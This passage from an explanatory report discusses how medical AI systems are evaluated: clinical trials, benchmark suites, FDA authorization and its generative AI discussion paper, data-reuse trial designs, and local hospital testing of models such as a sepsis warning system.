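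The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because it counts every extra cancer found at screening as a success. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So the AI procedure found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have come to light after more than two years, and some might never have harmed the woman. It is reassuring that the gain was in invasive cancers, because early growths that have not spread into surrounding tissue are more likely to be harmless.

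A benchmark of old mammograms could have shown how well the system recognizes known cancers, but not how many cancers would appear in the next two years under the new procedure or whether radiologists would become careless with images that the system had rated as low-risk. The trial covers all of this because it tested the whole procedure. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take longer.

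Trials of language models in ordinary care are rarer. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities in Kenya to use their electronic record system with or without a language model. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it, but the interval, 0.55 to 1.08, included the possibility of no difference.

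Adjustments rarely reverse the direction of a result, and this reversal suggests that the two groups of patients or clinicians differed to begin with. The researchers concluded that the system was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. Only 2 percent of patients had a treatment failure, so even a very good adviser had little room to improve on this measure, a limit that can't be inferred from a high benchmark score.

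### Trials take too long for software

The Swedish trial enrolled its first participant in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. Companies update language models several times a year, so they would have replaced a model long before a trial like this one produced a result. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and all three models were out of date when their paper appeared in February 2026. Benchmark suites are cheap and quick enough to run on every new model.

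The strongest argument for benchmarks is that they can help screen out poor systems before a trial. If a chatbot doesn't recognize bleeding around the brain from a full description, it is very unlikely to do so when a frightened person mentions only half of the symptoms. Stress tests with missing images, like those by Gu and colleagues, can help screen out systems that rely on shortcuts. Screening only requires that very low scores predict poor care, even if the highest score doesn't predict the best care.

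Requiring a minimum benchmark score therefore makes more sense than choosing the top-scoring model. In the UK study, Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when working alone but mentioned them most often in conversations with participants. Even so, people who used it gave the fewest relevant conditions in their answers. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a hospital that had tested only the top scorer could not have discovered such a reversal.

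Some studies with people are quick. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in all. Sivaraman and colleagues needed seven weeks and offered each physician $75. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in less than three months. Most of the delay comes from publication and from outcomes that take years to appear. A developer could run a study like the first two before releasing a major new version, even if a trial of every version is impractical.

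### Reusing data from earlier trials

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make trials smaller. The design, called BRIDGE, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. It applies to models that flag high-risk patients for a further step, such as an extra scan.

Suppose a trial has already tested an old model by randomly assigning the women it flagged to an MRI scan or to normal care. A new model will flag many of the same women. For them, the old trial has already measured the benefit of the scan, and it doesn't matter which model flagged them. The new trial mainly has to recruit women whom only the new model flags. The overall benefit is then a weighted average:

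benefit = overlap × benefit for women both models flag + (1 − overlap) × benefit for women only the new model flags

If the overlap is 46.6 percent, and the scan prevents six advanced cancers per 1,000 women in the first group and four in the second, the benefit is 0.466 × 6 + 0.534 × 4, or about 4.9 per 1,000.

Nercessian and colleagues ran two breast cancer models on 130,712 mammograms and compared the 5 percent that each rated as most at risk. They also simulated a trial of the newer model, Mirai. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women. If an equally large trial of the older model already existed, the new trial could reuse 9,503 of its records (46.6 percent) and would need only 10,889 new participants. It would also save 1,901 MRI scans, or about $2.85 million at $1,500 per scan.

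The saving depends on how similar the models are. Hospitals often retrain their sepsis systems, and the overlap between two versions was 64.8 percent. But when the older breast cancer model predicted breast density instead of cancer risk, its overlap with Mirai was 2.5 percent, and almost nothing could be reused. The design also does little to shorten the wait for outcomes. The outcome in the simulated trial was advanced cancer within three years, so the newly recruited women would still need all three years of follow-up.

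Reused data can also go out of date. If more high-risk women take a drug that prevents breast cancer now than during the old trial, fewer will develop the disease, and the old data will make the scan appear to prevent more cancers than it now would. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for such problems that covers the patients, the outcome, the treatment and how clinicians use the model.

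The last item is the hardest to satisfy. The design assumes that patients with the same prediction get the same care whichever model made it. This is reasonable if a flag automatically leads to an MRI appointment, but doubtful for sepsis warnings, where clinicians decide what to do and often overrule the system. They may also respond differently if they know that a newer model produced the warning. Before reusing data from an old sepsis trial, a hospital would have to give both models to some of its clinicians and check that they respond to them in the same way.

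## What regulators and hospitals can use a suite for

Trials that follow patients are too slow and expensive to run for every product and update, so regulators and hospitals make many of their decisions on weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues expected a benchmark suite to help regulators by giving them indicators to measure and baselines for comparison. Once a regulator allows a company to sell a product, a hospital still has to decide whether it suits its own patients and staff, and a shared suite helps less with that decision.

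### What the FDA accepts now

The 2019 proposal listed 31 AI devices authorized by the FDA. The FDA's own list had 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The true number is probably higher. According to the agency's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the list is not comprehensive, and staff find devices mainly by looking for AI terms in published summaries.

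Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 such devices among the 1,247 on an earlier version of the list, or 96 percent. The baseline in these applications is an older product, which may not be the best system available. Huang and colleagues wanted comparisons with the best available system and with what clinicians achieve without the product.

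Small losses can also add up. If each new product is one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, a difference most studies are too small to detect, the sixth will be five points less sensitive than the first. Testing all six on the same cases would reveal this.

The FDA says it reviews each device's safety and effectiveness, including whether the company's studies suit the intended use. But its public summaries leave out most of what companies submit, so a hospital often can't compare two products for the same job. The best argument for a shared suite in regulation is that it would allow this comparison. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) likewise names direct comparison on identical data as the main advantage of benchmarks.

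A medical AI device can be authorized without anyone having measured its effect on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search could have missed trials that don't name the product or were registered outside the United States. Even if it missed nine out of ten devices evaluated on such outcomes, the total would be only about 30.

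Sources disagree on whether any authorized device uses generative AI, such as a language model. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* says none did as of September 2026. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation, but its medical decisions follow a fixed protocol, which may explain the disagreement.

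### Benchmarks in the FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that gives benchmarks a large role. It suggests assessing these devices somewhat like doctors, with an exam, then supervised practice, then ongoing checks. The exam would consist of benchmarks, though companies could add their own tests. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA defines benchmarks as published, reusable tests and data sets.

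Innolitics lists ten abilities that the benchmarks might cover. Existing suites already test some of them:

| Group | Abilities | Similar existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty | NOHARM |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | MedHELM, Medmarks, KlinikeBench |
| Generalizability | Consistent answers when the wording changes, equal performance across groups of patients | The altered questions of Gu and colleagues |
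| Agents only | Safe planning, noticing when a tool fails, asking a person before irreversible steps | PhysicianBench |

Under the first heading, a device would lose points for missing an emergency and also for sending everyone to the emergency department. The second penalty would correct a weakness of rubrics that reward caution.

A device that did well on the exam would still need clinical confirmation. This could be a test on old patient records, a silent run in a hospital where nobody sees the output, encounters with actors playing patients, a review of real cases by clinicians, or a prospective study. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarks may not capture problems with users, workflow or the patient population. The FDA would require more evidence when a device acts more independently or a mistake could do more harm, so advice on insulin doses would need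 more evidence than advice on poison ivy.

In the paper, the FDA also suggests that, for questions with no single correct answer, a device be compared with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. It asks whether the device should sometimes be compared instead with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. This is close to the state-of-the-practice baseline of 2019, but it defines "practice" more precisely for places with few doctors.

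Two of the FDA's conditions would rule out most of the scores that companies now advertise. First, the company would have to test the finished product, with its instructions, search functions and safeguards, so a language model's HealthBench score would be weak evidence of how well a device built on that model performs. Second, the graders, including any language models, would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. OpenAI's use of GPT-4.1 to grade its own models would fail that condition.

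The FDA is also worried about contamination and saturation in public benchmarks, and asks whether qualified third parties could keep test data that developers never see. These third parties could hold the final test set that regulators rely on.

A regulator would need far more cases than most medical benchmarks have. If a device makes severe errors at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives p of about 3/n. So a device that made no severe errors in 100 cases, the number NOHARM started with, could still make them in 3 percent of patients. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would have to complete about 3,000 cases without a severe error. An automatic benchmark can test that many cheaply, an advantage over a small clinical study if the cases resemble the device's patients.

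None of this is policy yet. According to the FDA's page, the paper does not set out what evidence the agency expects, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal guidance could be years away, because the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices took years to produce results.

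### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices authorized, has lobbied for this change since 2024. It argues that a study before launch measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

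The trade makes sense for a device whose mistakes are minor and easy to notice. It is much riskier for one that might miss strokes, because monitoring detects a failure only after it has affected patients, perhaps many if the failure is rare. A benchmark with thousands of emergency cases could find some of these failures before anyone is harmed.

### Europe and the United Nations

Lunde observes that FDA clearance of a device often enables its sale around the world, including in poorer countries where nobody has tested it on local patients.

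European Union law normally requires a clinical evaluation of each medical device, based on clinical data for its intended purpose. The EU's AI Act directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but this does not amount to accepting a benchmark score as evidence that a device is safe.

In 2018, two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization (WHO), set up a focus group on AI for health to build shared medical benchmarks. It had separate teams for topics such as tuberculosis, snakebite and symptom checkers, and planned to score systems on test data that their developers had not seen. The group ended in 2023, and a broader Global Initiative on AI for Health took over. The focus group produced guidance documents and prototype software, but no standard test that regulators require.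 According to Bielick and colleagues, WHO's more recent guidance stresses testing systems where they will be used.

### The argument for local tests

Bielick and colleagues want patients to share in decisions about evaluation, and argue that evaluation should be local, specific to the task and continually renewed. They accept that benchmarks track technical progress but consider them weak evidence about any particular hospital.

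They illustrate this with an AI system that reads medical images in two hospitals. At a university hospital, the system gives a second opinion to specialists, who can catch many of its mistakes. At a community hospital with many uninsured patients, it supports general radiologists who have no specialist to ask, and more of the images come from lower-quality portable machines. The same error rate could be acceptable in the first hospital and dangerous in the second. A shared suite could include portable images, but it couldn't reproduce the staffing of every hospital.

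Their main example of a failed system is a sepsis warning system from Epic, a large maker of electronic health records. The original study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), tested the system on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the system gave a warning in only 843 of those. It gave 6,971 warnings in all, so about 12 percent were correct.

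The Epic study is strong evidence against relying on a developer's own figures. It is weaker evidence that every hospital needs its own test, because other hospitals could use the Michigan researchers' findings. An independent suite with records from several hospitals would probably have found the problem before hundreds of hospitals installed the system.

### How many hospitals check their systems

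*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 2,425 US hospitals answered a survey and that about 65 percent used predictive models. Of the hospitals with models, 61 percent checked accuracy locally and 44 percent checked for bias, according to the abstract of the original study by Nong and colleagues. Bielick and colleagues give the same percentages but mistakenly report 2,425 as the number of hospitals using models.

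The survey is also from 2023. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give official figures for two years. They count 1,696 hospitals with predictive AI in 2023 and 1,587 in 2024:

| Share of hospitals with predictive AI that | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy for all or most models | 63% | 71% |
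| Checked accuracy for at least a few | 80% | 82% |
| Checked bias for all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Checked bias for at least a few | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after introducing them | not asked | 58% |

The situation is therefore better than Bielick and colleagues suggest, and improving. In 2024, another 15 percent of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy, which leaves only about 3 percent that said they had checked none of their models. But the survey doesn't show how good the checks were. One hospital might have compared predictions with outcomes for 10,000 patients and another for 50, and both could truthfully say they had checked accuracy.

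Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and those that used it were less likely to check it. Nong told McDill that such hospitals buy "off the shelf" products that companies may have designed for very different patients.

### Why systems get worse

The argument for repeated tests rests partly on a study of four machine-learning models and 1.83 million records, in which performance declined gradually over 2.5 years, most noticeably at one year. Bielick and colleagues take this finding from a 2025 review, *Keeping medical AI healthy*, rather than from the study itself. They call the decline significant but don't say how large it was. With that many records, a drop in AUC from 0.800 to 0.795 could be statistically significant and make no difference to a clinic. The study is good evidence that models can decline, but it isn't good evidence that every hospital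 should retest once a year.

A model's performance can decline because patients, treatments or record-keeping change. It can also appear to decline because doctors act on the model's warnings and prevent the deaths it predicted. Bielick and colleagues cite a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions in which acting on a model's predictions made later predictions less accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would die without extra treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and save 15, the share of warnings that appear correct falls from 30 to 15 percent. If the hospital switched the model off for that reason, 15 more of every 100 such patients would die.

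This is the reverse of the radiotherapy example by van Amsterdam and colleagues, where the AUC rose as more patients died. Anyone monitoring a model needs to know what treatment the flagged patients received, because either a rise or a fall in accuracy can be misleading without that information.

A fixed suite can't detect most of these changes. If the software and test cases stay the same, so does the score, apart from random variation in the answers, even if the hospital's patients become entirely different. Rerunning a suite can detect changes in the software, such as when an AI company updates the model behind a device without the device maker's involvement. To find changes in the patients, a hospital has to look at recent patients. The FDA's paper suggests combining repeated benchmarking with clinicians' reviews of real cases and statistical checks for changes in the data.

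### What a small hospital can't measure

Suppose a hospital has 50 patients with sepsis a year and its warning system catches 40 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The hospital could not reliably tell a good system from a mediocre one, and after a year it would have trouble noticing a ten-point decline.

Rare diseases are harder still. If a disease affects one in 10,000 admitted patients, a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year will see about one case per decade, however much it spends on local testing. Five hundred such hospitals pooling their cases would have about 50 a year, which is enough for a rough test.

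Bielick and colleagues concede that local tests can be statistically impossible for rare conditions. For these, they suggest pooling data from similar hospitals, relying on national results while stating the uncertainty clearly, or limiting the AI system to common conditions. They question whether anyone should use a system at a hospital that can't afford to evaluate it safely. They also want companies to supply ready-made testing tools and governments to pay for shared facilities.

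Making companies and governments pay for testing is sensible, since the hospitals with the fewest resources would otherwise have the least protection. But keeping AI out of poor hospitals until they can test it could also harm patients. A rural hospital without a radiologist at night may be better off with a system that has done well at 30 other hospitals than with none. The FDA's question about what care a patient would otherwise get applies here too.

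In 2024, 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that made their record system. When hundreds of hospitals have bought the same product, it is wasteful for each to evaluate it from scratch.

### Combining shared and local results

A hospital can use a shared suite to rule out poor products, then run the best candidate on its own patients for a few months without showing clinicians the output, so that it can't affect their decisions. Staff later compare the output with the final diagnoses. This trial takes few resources and can reveal practical faults that no shared suite tests for, such as a mismatch in the units used for a laboratory value.

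The hospital can also combine the two results mathematically. Say a warning system had an average sensitivity of 85 percent at many other hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 points between them. At a new hospital, it catches 35 of 50 cases, or 70 percent, with a standard error of about 6.5 points. Each result gets a weight that depends on its precision:

weight of the local result = 5² / (5² + 6.5²) = 0.37

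The combined estimate is 0.37 × 70 + 0.63 × 85, or about 79 percent. The local result is a reason for concern but not for rejecting the system. If the hospital had found the same 70 percent in 500 cases, the standard error would be about 2 points, the local result would have a weight of 0.86, and the combined estimate would be 72 percent. A small hospital therefore relies mostly on the shared evidence, and its own results count for more as cases accumulate. The method fails if the hospital is very unlike the others, because their average is then a poor guide to how the system performs there.

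Federated evaluation, in which a system is sent to each hospital and tested on the data there, can produce both kinds of evidence. Each hospital learns how well the system performs on its own patients, and the combined results show how much performance varies between hospitals. Karargyris and colleagues intend MedPerf to supply evidence to regulators as well as hospitals. MedPerf's benchmark committees would spare small hospitals from designing tests themselves, but someone would have to pay these hospitals to take part, or the pooled results would come mainly from large ones.

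### Who keeps a suite up to date

Huang and colleagues wanted senior clinicians and other specialists to update the suite as medicine and clinics change, but did not say who would pay for the updates. Most of the benchmarks in the MedCheck audit had no clear maintenance plan, which is unsurprising when researchers build a benchmark for a paper and then move on to other work.

A suite's scores can become misleading within a few years if nobody updates its reference answers. If new guidelines make 3 percent of the answers wrong each year, about 11 percent (1 − 0.97⁴) will be wrong after four years. A model that follows current guidelines could then score about 11 points lower than an equally able one that follows the old ones, and a hospital that chose the higher-scoring model would get more outdated advice.

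Recording which guideline each reference answer depends on would help maintainers find the affected cases when a medical society changes its advice on a drug. They can then have clinicians revise or remove those cases and publish a new, dated version of the suite. Guidelines also differ between countries and sometimes between hospitals, so some cases need more than one acceptable answer.

Updating a suite makes it harder for regulators to compare a device's current score with its score at authorization. The simplest solution is to test the device on both the old and new versions. The unchanged cases show whether the software has changed, and the revised ones show whether it has kept up with medicine. If regulators rely on a suite, a public body or an industry fee would be a more dependable source of money than research grants, because the suite needs continual upkeep.

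### Checking a diagnosis against the suite

Huang and colleagues expected senior clinicians on the ward to review an AI system's diagnoses themselves and junior ones to check them against the suite. But the suite has no reference answer for a new patient. If an AI system tells a junior doctor that a mole is a melanoma, the suite has biopsy results for thousands of other moles but not for this one. The doctor could look up the ten most similar cases and find that eight were melanomas, but that would only be a second opinion, because predicting a result from similar cases is itself a simple form of AI. This method can be wrong, needs its own evaluation, and may make the same mistakes as the first system if both depend on the same photographs.

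A suite could teach junior doctors when to doubt a system's diagnosis. Suppose the system misdiagnosed 30 percent of the suite's 200 moles on the soles of the feet, but only 5 percent of moles elsewhere. A doctor who knows this will examine a mole on the sole more carefully or ask a senior colleague. Doctors could also practice on cases from the suite, deciding whether to accept the system's diagnosis before they see the correct one. The sepsis experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which clinicians were often wrong despite nearly perfect advice, suggest that such practice is needed. It should use cases set aside for teaching, to avoid contamination.

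The diagnosis for a patient on the ward has to come from a biopsy, further tests or the course of the illness. Once it is known, the maintainers could add the case to the next version of the suite, with the patient's consent. They would need to check that the final diagnosis was based on such evidence and not on a doctor simply accepting the AI system's opinion. Otherwise the system's mistakes would become reference answers for later systems.
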